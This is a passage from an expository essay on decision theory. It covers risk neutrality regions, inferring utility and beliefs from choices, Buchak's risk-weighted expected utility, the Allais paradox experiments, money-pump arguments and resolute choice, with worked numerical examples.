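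| Even chance of two bundles (flour, butter) | Expected utility | Sure bundle with the same averages | Its utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) or (100, 100) | 50 | (50, 50) | 50 |
| (0, 100) or (100, 100) | 50 | (50, 100) | 70.7 |
| (20, 80) or (80, 20) | 40 | (50, 50) | 50 |

An observer who saw only gambles like the one in the top row and recorded only the flour would conclude that the baker is risk-neutral toward flour. But if she already has 100 kilos of butter, she will trade an even chance of 0 or 100 kilos of flour for a sure 25 kilos.

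In *Risk Neutrality Regions*, Kannai, Selden and colleagues (2015) count an agent as risk-neutral toward a gamble if it is indifferent between the gamble and receiving the gamble's average amount of each good for certain. They call a set of such gambles a risk neutrality region. An expected-utility maximiser is risk-neutral toward every gamble on two goods only if its utility is a constant plus a fixed amount for each unit of each good. With other utility functions, it can still be risk-neutral toward some gambles.

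In their first example, the amounts c₁ and c₂ lie between 0 and 5, and utility is

600c₁ + 600c₂ − (c₂ − c₁)² − (c₂ − c₁)⁴.

The agent likes both goods and dislikes a gap between their amounts. An even chance of (1, 1.5) or (2, 2.5) has an expected utility of 2,099.6875, the same as the utility of the average bundle (1.5, 2), so the agent is risk-neutral about this gamble. The two utilities are equal because the gap is 0.5 in all three bundles, which keeps the two subtracted terms constant, and the rest of the utility function is linear. An even chance of (1, 1.5) or (2, 3.5) has an expected utility of 2,396.1875, less than the 2,398 of its average bundle. The agent is risk-averse about this gamble because the gap varies.

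Another of their examples shows how a region could mislead someone who studies savings. A consumer has an income of 1, spends c₁ now and puts the rest into a risky asset, which pays for her later consumption c₂. Her utility is

5.5c₁ + 5c₂ − (c₁ − 0.5)²(c₂² + 4).

She spends half her income now if the asset returns 1.3 or 0.9 times her investment with equal probability. She still spends half if the returns are 2.1 or 0.1, which have the same average but a much wider spread. With an average return of 1.1, the first two terms add up to 5.5 in expectation however she divides her income, so she only has to make the last term as small as possible. That term is zero when c₁ is 0.5. Her utility is linear in later consumption at that level of present spending, but she is risk-averse at other levels. If she had to spend 0.3 now, for example, she would prefer a sure 0.5 later to an even chance of 0.2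 or 0.8.

To find these regions, Kannai and colleagues use the least concave utility function, an idea that goes back to Bruno de Finetti and Gérard Debreu. Among the concave functions that rank sure bundles in a given order, it bends least, in the sense that all the others are concave transformations of it. For the baker's ranking, this function is √(xy). Any other function with the same ranking has the form g(√(xy)), and if it is concave, it must be concave when flour and butter increase together, so g is concave. A baker with the utility function (xy)^¼ makes the same choices among sure bundles but is risk-averse even toward the gamble in the table's top row, which she would trade for a sure 25 kilos of each good. We could not tell from her choices among sure bundles that she has no risk neutrality region of this kind.

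### When a growing record of choices is enough

In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) study when a utility function estimated from a growing number of choices approaches the one that produced them. They argue that uniqueness does not guarantee this, though decision theorists often treat it as sufficient. Even if only one utility function represents an agent's preferences, apart from rescalings, a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger sets of choices and still converge to a function that does not represent those preferences.

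Rescaling alone can cause this. The functions x, x/2, x/3 and so on all represent the linear agent perfectly, but they approach zero at every amount, and a function that is zero everywhere represents an agent that does not care about money. We can prevent this by fixing the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1. A finite record also leaves gaps between the amounts tested. If we have tested only $40 and $41, a function with a sharp spike at $40.50 fits our data as well as a smooth one. An agent that always prefers more money cannot have such a spike, because its utility for $40.50 must lie between its utilities for $40 and $41.

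Chambers and colleagues rely on the same kind of assumption. Their options are bets that pay amounts of money that depend on the state of the world, and the agent prefers a bet that pays more in every state. They show that enough choices between pairs of bets can then approximate the agent's preferences as closely as we like. They also show that, for expected-utility maximisers and several other kinds of agent, an experiment that recovers the preferences also recovers the utility function. Their results allow for mistakes, as long as the agent is more likely to choose the bet it prefers and the odds do not get arbitrarily close to even.

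More data helps only if it includes new kinds of choice. A million deliveries of flour and butter in equal amounts would not show that the baker is risk-averse toward flour.

### Risk in a world without chance

None of these gambles needs a random device. Suppose someone sealed either $100 or nothing in an envelope yesterday. The contents are settled, but an agent that does not know them must still weigh the two possibilities. The textbook chapter *Risk* calculates expected utility from the agent's credences, or degrees of belief, which can lie between 0 and 1 even if the world is entirely deterministic. Even a bet on whether the millionth decimal digit of π is odd, which has only one possible answer, is a gamble for anyone who has not looked it up.

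The participant in the LessWrong dispute said that risk-neutral behaviour needs an environment with potential risks. That requirement is therefore easier to meet than it seems, because an agent's ignorance of the outcome is enough to create risk. Conversely, an agent that is wrongly certain of an outcome sees no risk. If it is convinced that a coin has two heads, it will choose a toss that pays $100 on heads over a sure $60, whether it is the linear, square-root or squaring agent.

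### Unknown beliefs

Once risk depends on what the agent believes, an observer has to work out both the agent's beliefs and its risk attitude. Suppose an agent would sell the sealed envelope for $25 but no less. This could be the square-root agent giving the $100 a probability of one half, or the linear agent giving it a probability of one quarter. The table also shows what each agent would demand for the opposite bet, which pays $100 if the envelope is empty.

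| Utility | Credence that the envelope holds $100 | Certainty equivalent of the envelope | Certainty equivalent of the opposite bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.25 | $25 | $75 |
| √x | 0.5 | $25 | $25 |
| x² | 0.0625 | $25 | $96.82 |

The envelope alone doesn't distinguish the three agents, but adding the opposite bet does. An agent that values both bets equally must consider the two possibilities equally likely, whatever the shape of its utility function. The philosopher Frank Ramsey used this idea in the 1920s to measure belief and desire together. Once we find an event the agent considers as likely as not, we can use it as a fair coin and build the utility scale as before. An environment therefore has to offer bets against events as well as on them.

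### When the value of money depends on the state

Ramsey's test works only if a prize is worth the same to the agent whichever way the event turns out. Suppose a farmer's utility is linear in dollars within any given year, but she values each dollar three times as highly in a drought as in a normal year, and she thinks the two kinds of year are equally likely. She would buy an insurance policy that costs $60 and pays $100 in a drought, even though its average payout is only $50. In a drought she gains $40, which she values as much as $120 in a normal year, and in a normal year she loses $60. Her purchase can look like risk aversion, but she buys the policy because it moves money to where she values it more. She would be indifferent between $50 for certain and a coin toss for $100 if the coin were unrelated to the weather.

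Her beliefs are harder to infer. She values a bet that pays $100 in a drought at $75, and a bet that pays $100 in a normal year at $25. An observer who assumed that a dollar is worth the same to her in a drought as in a normal year would conclude that she gives drought a probability of three quarters.

This ambiguity is general. If the agent has credence q in a state and values an amount x in that state at u(x), the state contributes q × u(x) to the option's expected utility. Multiplying q by any positive number and dividing u by the same number leaves this product unchanged. Dividing all the credences by their sum then makes them add up to one without changing the ranking of options. The agent's choices among bets on the states therefore fit many combinations of beliefs and values. The expected-utility model of Chambers and colleagues rules out this ambiguity by assuming that a single utility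 function applies in every state.

Dividing u by a constant does not change the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, so the curvature within each state is unaffected. For that curvature to be measured, the environment must offer gambles on something that does not change the value of the prizes, such as a coin toss that pays out only in a drought.

### Does an agent that never meets a gamble have a risk attitude?

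Suppose an agent only ever chooses among guaranteed amounts of money, knows each amount in advance, and always takes the largest. Its choices reveal only how it ranks those amounts. Whether it is risk-neutral depends on what preferences are, which philosophers and economists dispute.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate two claims that are both called revealed preference. The epistemological claim is that choices are the only evidence economists may use. The ontological claim is that economic theories are also only about choices and patterns of choice, not mental states. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. On that view, an agent in a riskless world may well have an attitude to risk, and gambles are only our way of finding out what it is.

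Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real mental states. They point out that the subject matter of a science can go far beyond its evidence, as when archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. Their main argument compares preferences with electrons. In any normal science, we provisionally accept the existence of whatever our best theories need, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Our best theories of economic decisions include preferences and beliefs, so if economics is a normal science, we should accept them on the same terms.

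This argument does not show that our riskless agent has a risk attitude. A preference ordering is enough to explain its choices, and Dietrich and List accept that a theory should not include more than it needs. They note that when there is no risk and an agent chooses consistently, exactly one preference ordering fits its choices, but that the theory may no longer be unique if we allow explanations with a different mathematical structure. A vNM utility function has such a structure, and the functions x and √x both fit the agent's choices.

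The mentalist can answer that other evidence might decide between risk attitudes that fit the same choices. Dietrich and List discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, but the small one when the large is gone. He may be polite, or he may have strange and complicated tastes in apples. Both explanations fit his choices, but they lead us to expect different answers if we ask him for his reasons, and perhaps different choices elsewhere. Similarly, we could ask a person in a riskless world what she would do if offered a coin toss.

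We also need to know which differences between utility functions reflect differences between agents. According to Dietrich and List, most economists think there is no fact about whether an agent's vNM utility function is u or 2u. No gamble could distinguish the two. But a single coin toss could distinguish x from √x, so that difference is real if there is a fact about what the agent would do when offered the toss.

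#### Actual and possible choices

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict form of behaviourism in 2008. As Dietrich and List describe their position, two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. If we count only the choices an agent actually makes, then in a riskless world the linear agent and the square-root agent are the same agent described in two ways. Facing risk is then part of having a risk attitude, so the agent acquires one only when it faces a gamble.

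*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives an example that counts against this reading. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, when she wants to stay calm. If we watch her only on days without meetings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything we see. It is still wrong about her, because she would choose tea before a meeting. Similarly, an agent in a riskless world never faces a gamble, so a utility function can fit all its observed choices and still be wrong about what it would choose if offered one.

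Behaviourists can avoid this objection by counting hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that a behavioural view of this kind makes decision theory widely applicable. We can describe consistent choices in the same way whether people make them out of habit, on impulse or after long thought, and we don't need to know what goes on inside the chooser. Researchers have applied the theory to rats and pigeons as well. If hypothetical choices count, our riskless agent has an attitude to risk if it would choose consistently among gambles.

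Thoma also objects that the preferences in decision theory are much more detailed than ordinary desires. The woman wants coffee, or wants to be calm, but she may never have formed an attitude toward coffee on days without meetings. The objection is even stronger for gambles, since hardly anyone has compared $40 with a 63% chance of $100 before being asked. Beck replies that a preference could be the whole mechanism that produces the choices, and that most of this mechanism need not be conscious. He argues that mentalism then applies as widely as behaviourism.

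#### Causes and beliefs

Beck raises two older objections to behaviourism. One is that if preferring an option just means choosing it, the preference cannot cause the choice. The other is that we cannot infer preferences from choices without knowing what the agent believes. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream, and we would be wrong to predict that he will do it again.

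Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, responds to the objection about beliefs by granting that economists must describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs, but maintains that they can still treat preference as a matter of choice. Beck doubts that the concession can stay so small, because an agent believes countless things about its options, and we can't decide which of them belong in the description without knowing which ones affect its motivation. For attitudes to risk, some concession about beliefs is unavoidable. An agent that takes a coin toss because it thinks the coin has two heads has not chosen a gamble, and we cannot tell this from its behaviour alone.

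Treating preferences as dispositions answers the objection about causes. Guala (2019) argues that preferences are dispositions rather than patterns of behaviour or mental states, and that they depend on beliefs and can have many different causes inside the agent. Vredenburgh's *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* argues that dispositions to choose can causally explain choices, even if different psychological mechanisms produce them in different agents. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and its fragility helps explain why it breaks if somebody does. On this view, an agent that never faces a gamble can similarly be risk-neutral.

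Okasha (2015) holds in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the better interpretation depends on the purpose. He prefers the mentalist reading when we use decision theory to describe agents, but argues that we need the behaviourist reading when we use the theory to say how they should choose. To predict what our riskless agent will do when gambles first appear, we have to know how it produces its choices.

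#### Three programs

Three simple computer programs show where these views agree. Each stores the function √x and picks the option with the highest value, so all three take the largest sure amount. They differ in how they treat gambles:

- Program A averages the square roots of the possible prizes, weighted by their probabilities.
- Program B averages the dollars first and then takes the square root.
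- Program C has no rule for options with more than one possible outcome, and stops with an error message.

Program A is risk-averse and program B is risk-neutral toward dollars, even if neither ever runs on a gamble. Program C has no attitude to risk. The dispositional view and Thoma's version of behaviourism both imply this directly. Mentalists such as Dietrich and List should accept it too, because they identify mental states partly by their role, and the stored square root plays a different role in each program. Reading the code can tell us which program we have, but only if we look at how the code uses the function as well as at the function's shape.

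If a programmer later gives program C a rule for gambles, it will acquire an attitude to risk, but its earlier choices and stored function don't determine which one. A person or an animal that has never dealt with chance may resemble program C more than the other two programs, in which case the first gambles we offer might form the attitude we wanted to measure.

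## Is every optimising agent risk-neutral toward its own utility function?

An expected-utility maximiser is risk-neutral toward its own vNM utility by definition. But an agent can optimise consistently without maximising the expected value of any function of its outcomes, and such an agent has no vNM utility to be risk-neutral toward.

### Why no agent is risk-averse in vNM utility

Suppose we describe an agent as getting a utility of 0 from a day at home, 0.9 from a day at the beach and 2 from a day in the mountains. We add that it prefers the beach for certain to an even chance of home or the mountains. If the numbers are vNM utilities, this description contradicts itself, because the gamble has an expected utility of 1 and the agent would therefore take it.

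If the agent does have this preference, the numbers are wrong. Its vNM utility for the beach must be above the midpoint of the other two, for example 1.2. The beach then has the higher expected utility, and the agent is again risk-neutral toward its utility.

We can repair any single preference of this kind, but we can't always repair all of an agent's preferences at once. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees a suitable function if the preferences satisfy the axioms. The converse is also true and easier to prove. Suppose an agent ranks all gambles by the expected value of some function f on outcomes, and let F(A) be the expected value of f for gamble A. Then each axiom follows:

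- Completeness and transitivity hold because F(A) is a number, and numbers have a complete and transitive order.
- Reduction holds because F(A) depends only on the final probabilities of the outcomes.
- Independence holds because a gamble that yields A with probability p, and C otherwise, has the value p·F(A) + (1 − p)·F(C). If we replace A with B, the value changes by p·(F(B) − F(A)), and C drops out.
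- Continuity holds because if F(A) < F(B) < F(C), a mixture of A and C that yields C with probability (F(B) − F(A)) / (F(C) − F(A)) has a value of exactly F(B).

The function f can measure anything, such as dollars, hectares or the number of paperclips in the world. So there is a function of outcomes toward which an agent is risk-neutral on all gambles if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms.

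### A risk attitude that no utility function can reproduce

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility can describe an agent that has a clear and consistent attitude to risk but does not maximise ordinary expected utility, whatever numbers we assign to its outcomes. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth, 2019) describes the theory's agents by their probabilities, utilities and a risk function r, which converts probabilities into decision weights.

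Number a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Let P₂ be the probability of getting outcome 2 or better, P₃ the probability of getting outcome 3 or better, and so on. The value of the gamble is

u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + …

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which it is sure to get or improve on, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of that improvement. The function r is continuous and strictly increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p for every probability between 0 and 1, the agent is risk-averse, because it gives possible improvements less weight than their probabilities.

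In Neth's example, Alice and Bob both value money linearly and believe that a coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, but Bob will pay only 10 cents, so his r(½) is 0.1.

Buchak built on rank-dependent utility, a theory proposed by the economist John Quiggin in 1982 that also weights outcomes by their rank. Economists have mostly used such theories to describe what people do, whereas Buchak defends hers as an account of what a rational agent may do.

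Now take an agent whose utility is the number of dollars it receives and whose risk function is r(p) = p². It values an even chance of $100 or nothing at ¼ × 100 = $25, so it is indifferent between the gamble and a sure $25. Suppose we mix each option equally with a sure $100:

- The sure $25 becomes an even chance of $25 or $100, with a value of 25 + ¼ × 75 = $43.75.
- The coin toss becomes a three-in-four chance of $100, with a value of 9/16 × 100 = $56.25.

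Independence requires the agent to be indifferent between the two mixtures, but it prefers the three-in-four chance. No agent that maximises the expected value of a function f can have these preferences. If we set f($0) = 0 and f($100) = 1, the original indifference requires f($25) = ½. Both mixtures then have an expected f of ¾, so the agent would be indifferent between them. This holds for any shape of f, so neither rescaling the function nor changing its curvature helps.

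An observer could easily miss this. The square-root agent also values the coin toss at $25, and it values the three-in-four chance of $100 at (¾ × 10)² = $56.25. Both agents value a chance p of winning x dollars, and otherwise nothing, at p²x. The standard gambles in the previous section all have this form, so they would lead us to assign a square-root utility function to an agent that values money linearly. The agents disagree about the even chance of $25 or $100, which the square-root agent values at $56.25.

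The agent with r(p) = p² is still an optimiser, since it gives every gamble a number and picks the one with the highest number. But the number for a mixture is not the average of the numbers for its parts. The agent values an even chance of $25 or $100 at $43.75, which is less than the average of $62.50. An agent that ranks gambles by their worst outcome is also an optimiser in this sense. It violates continuity, since it prefers a sure $25 to any gamble that could leave it with nothing, even if the chance of $100 is 99.99%.

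Risk functions also make beliefs harder to measure. An observer who mistook Bob for an expected-utility maximiser with linear utility would conclude that he gives heads a probability of 10%. Neth points out that Ramsey's test for a fair event still works. If Bob doesn't mind whether the dollar is on heads or tails, the two have equal decision weights and so equal probabilities. Once an observer who knows Bob's utilities has found events with known probabilities, they can infer the weight r gives to each probability from Bob's bets on those events. They only need to measure r at fractions, because continuity determines its other values.

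### Allais's choices and the experiments

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which he expected people to violate expected utility theory. The prizes are in francs.

| Option | Chance of 500 million | Chance of 100 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, an expected-utility maximiser prefers A to B only if 0.11 × u(100 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(500 million). It prefers D to C only if 0.11 × u(100 million) is less than 0.10 × u(500 million), so no utility function satisfies both conditions.

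Stefánsson describes a common justification. In the choice between A and B, the chance of a better prize may not be worth the risk of ending up with nothing when a fortune was certain. In the choice between C and D, the agent will probably get nothing anyway, so a slightly higher risk is worth taking for a much larger prize. Leonard Savage, who helped found modern expected utility theory, violated it on Allais's test, then concluded that he had made a mistake and changed his mind.

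Buchak's rule can produce Allais's choices. An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p³ values A at 100 million francs and B at about 97.4 million, but C at 0.13 million and D at 0.5 million, so it chooses A over B and D over C. The agent with r(p) = p² chooses B and D, as many expected-utility maximisers would, so passing Allais's test does not prove that an agent satisfies independence.

Laboratory results depend heavily on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed data from 81 experiments. The standard pattern of A and D was significantly more common than the reverse pattern of B and C in 38 of them. The reverse pattern was more common in 16, and 27 showed no systematic difference. The table below gives some results they list in a working version of the paper, from experiments by Kahneman and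 Tversky, Conlisk, Huck and Müller, and Baillon and colleagues. Both patterns violate independence.

| Experiment | Prizes | Participants | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | Hypothetical, middle prize close to the highest | 75 | 58.7% | 0% |
| Conlisk, 1989 | Hypothetical millions | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, 1989 | Hypothetical millions, gambles split into stages | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
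| Huck and Müller, 2012, Dutch public | Hypothetical millions | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, 2012, Dutch public | Real, up to about $28 | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller, 2012, students | Real, up to about $28 | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues, 2016, one design | Real, up to about $23 | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

The Kahneman and Tversky row is the least reliable because Blavatskyy and colleagues had to reconstruct the patterns from the published totals, and one of the reconstructed counts was negative.

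Large hypothetical prizes make the standard pattern more likely, and so does a middle prize close to the highest one. Describing the gambles in stages makes it less likely, perhaps because people can then see the part that both options share. This suggests that some violations are mistakes. The reverse pattern also violates expected utility theory. It is most likely when the riskier option raises the chance of the lowest prize about as much as the chance of the highest. In the last experiment in the table, more than half of the participants showed the reverse pattern when choosing for real money.

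#### Is it just noise?

Allais also proposed a simpler test, the common-ratio effect. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, people choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The chances of winning in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so an expected-utility maximiser chooses the same prize both times. Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% of participants took the sure 3,000, but 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reports the effect in 85 of 143 experimental designs and its reverse in 15.

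Random errors could produce some of these results. Dividing all the winning chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a person who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them in the second pair. Someone who prefers 3,000 in both pairs might choose it 80% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. The economist Christina McGranaghan and her colleagues argued in 2024 that such errors bias ordinary choice tests. When they instead asked people to state values for the gambles, they found no systematic common-ratio effect.

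Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuation tests have biases of their own under common models of noisy choice. They propose counting the effect only if a majority chooses the safer option in the first pair and a majority chooses the riskier one in the second. In the models they study, noise alone does not produce such a reversal. By this stricter standard, 41% of the 143 designs show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10%.

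A sceptic can still explain a reversed majority by allowing for larger errors. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both pairs but choose at random in the second, while everyone else chooses the riskier option. Only one third of the group would then choose the safer option in the second pair. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a test that allows such large errors can hardly ever reject expected utility. They simulated choices by agents that violate expected utility, and this test detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,727 for their own test.

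They agree with McGranaghan and colleagues that the choice of prizes and probabilities matters. One simulated agent that violates independence showed the common-ratio effect in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. In all 383, the expected values of the first two options were within about 20% of each other. We may therefore need to choose gambles carefully to see that an agent has no vNM utility function.

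Psychologists and economists often explain Allais's choices by saying that people are attracted to certainty. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) report experiments that instead support aversion to receiving nothing as the explanation. But a very low vNM utility for receiving nothing would not explain the choices. B and D each have a one-percentage-point higher chance of nothing than their alternatives, so lowering that utility makes both worse relative to those alternatives by the same amount.

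### Can someone exploit an agent that violates independence?

Even if people violate the axioms, they may be wrong to do so. One argument is that an agent that violates them will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off whatever happens. The simplest version, which philosophers call a money pump, concerns transitivity. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps it has its original fruit and less money.

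We can build a similar trap for the agent with r(p) = p². It holds a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and $26 if it lands tails, which it values at 26 + ¼ × 74 = $44.50. We then offer two trades:

- Before the toss, the agent can pay $5 to replace the $26 with a second coin toss for $100 or nothing. The new ticket gives it a three-in-four chance of $100, worth $56.25, so it pays.
- If the first coin lands tails, the agent can swap the second toss for $26, for a fee of 50 cents. The toss alone is now worth only $25 to it, so it pays again.

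| | First coin lands heads | First coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the original ticket | $100 | $26 |
| Accepting both trades | $95 | $20.50 |

The trades cost the agent at least $5 however the coin lands. An expected-utility maximiser never makes this losing series of trades. If it prefers $26 to the second toss once the first coin has landed tails, independence ensures it has the same preference before that coin lands.

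#### Looking ahead

An agent that looks ahead can avoid this loss by not paying for the second toss, since it foresees that it will swap the toss for $26. But foresight can cause a different loss. Suppose the agent holds the ticket with the second toss and knows that after tails someone will offer it $26 in exchange, with no fee. Since it expects to accept, the ticket is now worth only $44.50 to it. It would therefore pay $5 to have the offer withdrawn, which raises the ticket's value to $51.25 after the $5 fee. It could have had the same benefit for free by refusing the offer. Stefánsson describes the general result as showing that agents who violate independence would do better by their own standards if they satisfied it.

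#### Resolute choice

Alternatively, the agent can choose a plan at the start and keep to it. It plans to hold the ticket with the second toss and refuse the $26 after tails, and it does so when the coin lands tails. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this policy "resolute choice" and defended it. The resolute agent loses no money in either trap, although it still violates independence.

After tails, however, the agent behaves oddly. It refuses $26 in favour of a coin toss for $100, though it would take the $26 if we offered it that choice on its own. The only difference is that an earlier coin could have landed heads but didn't. A defender can answer that the agent chose the whole plan when heads was still possible, and has learned nothing since that makes it a bad plan.

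Buchak's defence of risk weighting explains why the plan could be attractive. On her view, rational agents with the same beliefs and values can differ in how much weight they give to a gamble's worse outcomes. The value of the second toss therefore depends on the gamble it is part of. On its own, the toss raises the chance of $100 from 0 to 0.5 and the decision weight from 0 to 0.25. As part of the larger ticket, it raises the chance by less, from 0.5 to 0.75, but the decision weight by more, from 0.25 to 0.5625.

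#### Do coherence theorems settle the matter?

In the late 1980s the economist Peter Hammond derived expected utility theory from conditions on consistent choice over time. Stefánsson considers arguments of this kind compelling reasons to accept the theory. People sometimes call results like Hammond's coherence theorems and take them to show that any agent that avoids sure losses must maximise expected utility.

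This is too strong, because the resolute agent avoids the losses without maximising expected utility. Ruling that agent out requires also assuming that a choice should depend only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. This assumption is very close to independence, because the outcome after heads is the shared part of the two mixtures, and under the assumption the agent should ignore it once the coin has landed tails. Anyone who doubts independence therefore has much the same reason to doubt the assumption.

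The traps also work only if someone makes the right offers at the right times. An agent that rarely meets such offers may lose very little, and it can reasonably weigh that loss against the value of having the gambles it prefers. The arguments are strongest against an agent that violates independence and makes each choice afresh, because the trades it accepts can leave it worse off for certain.

### Describing outcomes more finely

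Some defenders of expected utility theory accept that Allais's choices can be rational but deny that they violate independence. They argue that the usual description treats two different outcomes as the same, because receiving nothing after turning down a certain fortune is a worse experience than receiving nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway.

Stefánsson illustrates this with a lottery of 100 numbered tickets. In one choice, only tickets 1 to 34 take part, and the options are £2,400 for certain or £2,500 unless ticket 1 comes up. In the other, all 100 tickets take part, and tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Suppose a person values money linearly but would suffer a disappointment as bad as losing £d if she ended up with nothing after turning down the sure £2,400. The risky option in the first choice is then worth (33 × 2,500 − d)/34 to her, which is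 less than £2,400 if d is greater than 900. In the second choice, no option is certain, so she expects no such disappointment and takes the risk, because 0.33 × 2,500 = £825 is more than 0.34 × 2,400 = £816. If d is greater than 900, she therefore makes Allais's choices while maximising expected utility.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) develops a general theory of this kind. In this theory, an outcome includes both what the agent receives and what it would have received from the option it rejected. Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio choices violate independence if outcomes are amounts of money, but they can satisfy it if outcomes also include what the rejected option would have given.

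#### What happens to the theory

The drawback of redescribing outcomes is that each description may have to include the whole gamble. Suppose we say that the agent with r(p) = p² values money linearly but dislikes "having run a risk", and we add this label to every outcome of a gamble. To match the agent's value for the even chance of $100 or nothing, running a risk must be as bad as losing $25. For the three-in-four chance of $100, it must be as bad as losing $18.75, and for an even chance of $40 or $60, only $5. A single label is not enough because how bad it is to run a risk depends on the gamble.

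But if an outcome's description can include the gamble it came from, we can describe any agent as maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent ranks gambles by some number V(G), where V can be any function. We can describe each outcome x of gamble G as "receiving x from G" and give it a utility of V(G), whatever x is. The expected utility of G is then V(G), so the agent maximises expected utility. This works for the agent that looks only at the worst outcome, and for one that prefers gambles with an odd number of prizes. If we allow such descriptions, these agents are trivially risk-neutral toward their utility, and knowing this doesn't help us predict what they will choose.

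Another problem is that the theorem assumes the agent can rank every mixture of the outcomes. If one outcome is "nothing, after turning down a sure £2,400", the agent must rank gambles that yield this outcome even in choices where nobody offers a sure £2,400. Such gambles cannot exist, so the agent could never show these preferences by choosing.

One remedy is to limit which differences count. The philosopher John Broome, who defends redescription, proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This keeps disappointment and excludes odd numbers of prizes, but we must decide which preferences are rational before we can apply the theory. Another remedy is to measure the feelings independently. If avoiding disappointment is worth more than £900 to the person, it should affect her other choices, and she should be more willing to take the risky option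 if she would never learn that she had missed a sure prize. Redescription can be informative if the same feeling has to explain several choices.

### Three meanings of "risk-averse"

People discussing decision theory online often argue about whether risk aversion is rational while using the term in different ways. The table compares three agents that all value a coin toss for $100 at $25, for different reasons. The first values dollars linearly but would give up $25 to avoid having gambled. The second is the square-root agent, which values each extra dollar less than the one before. The third has linear utility and r(p) = p².

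| Gamble | Dislikes having gambled | Values extra dollars less | Gives worse outcomes more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $0 or $100 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Three-in-four chance of $100 | $50 | $56.25 | $56.25 |
| Even chance of $25 or $100 | $37.50 | $56.25 | $43.75 |
| Even chance of $40 or $60 | $25 | $49.49 | $45 |

The agent that dislikes having gambled cares about how it got its money, much as someone might prefer earning $100 to stealing it. This preference is consistent, and the agent satisfies the axioms if we include whether it gambled in the description of each outcome. If we describe outcomes only as amounts of money, the agent violates the axioms, because it values a certain $100 at $100 but lowers that value to about $75 if there is even a one-in-a-million chance of losing the money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised that their system had no room for a "specific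 utility of gambling". The economist Ken Binmore explains, in a passage Stefánsson quotes, that reduction assumes an agent neither likes nor dislikes the act of gambling. Someone who enjoys suspense may prefer winning a prize through three coin tosses to winning it in a single draw with the same odds.

The square-root agent is risk-averse only toward dollars. It satisfies the axioms without any redescription and is risk-neutral toward its vNM utility.

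The agent with r(p) = p² is averse to risk in utility itself, if "utility" means the function u in Buchak's theory. This is consistent because u is not a vNM utility function. Buchak measures u differently, by comparing differences between outcomes in suitably matched gambles. Whether the aversion is irrational depends on whether rationality requires independence. Some people argue that it is irrational only by restating their definition of a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility.

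## Does the curvature of an inferred utility function show attitude to risk or the value of outcomes?

The curvature of a vNM utility function describes how an agent ranks gambles but does not explain the ranking. An agent may turn down a gamble on money because each extra dollar is worth less to it than the one before, because it dislikes risk as such, or for both reasons. Separating these reasons requires a measure of what sure outcomes are worth to the agent, which its choices among gambles on money do not provide.

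### Two readings of the same curve

Daniel Bernoulli gave the first explanation in 1738, while trying to solve a puzzle about a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 ducats if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 ducat to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli proposed that the benefit people get from money rises with the logarithm of their wealth. For someone who starts with nothing, the game is then worth the same as a certain 4 ducats. On this reading, the utility function is curved because each extra ducat benefits people less as they get richer.

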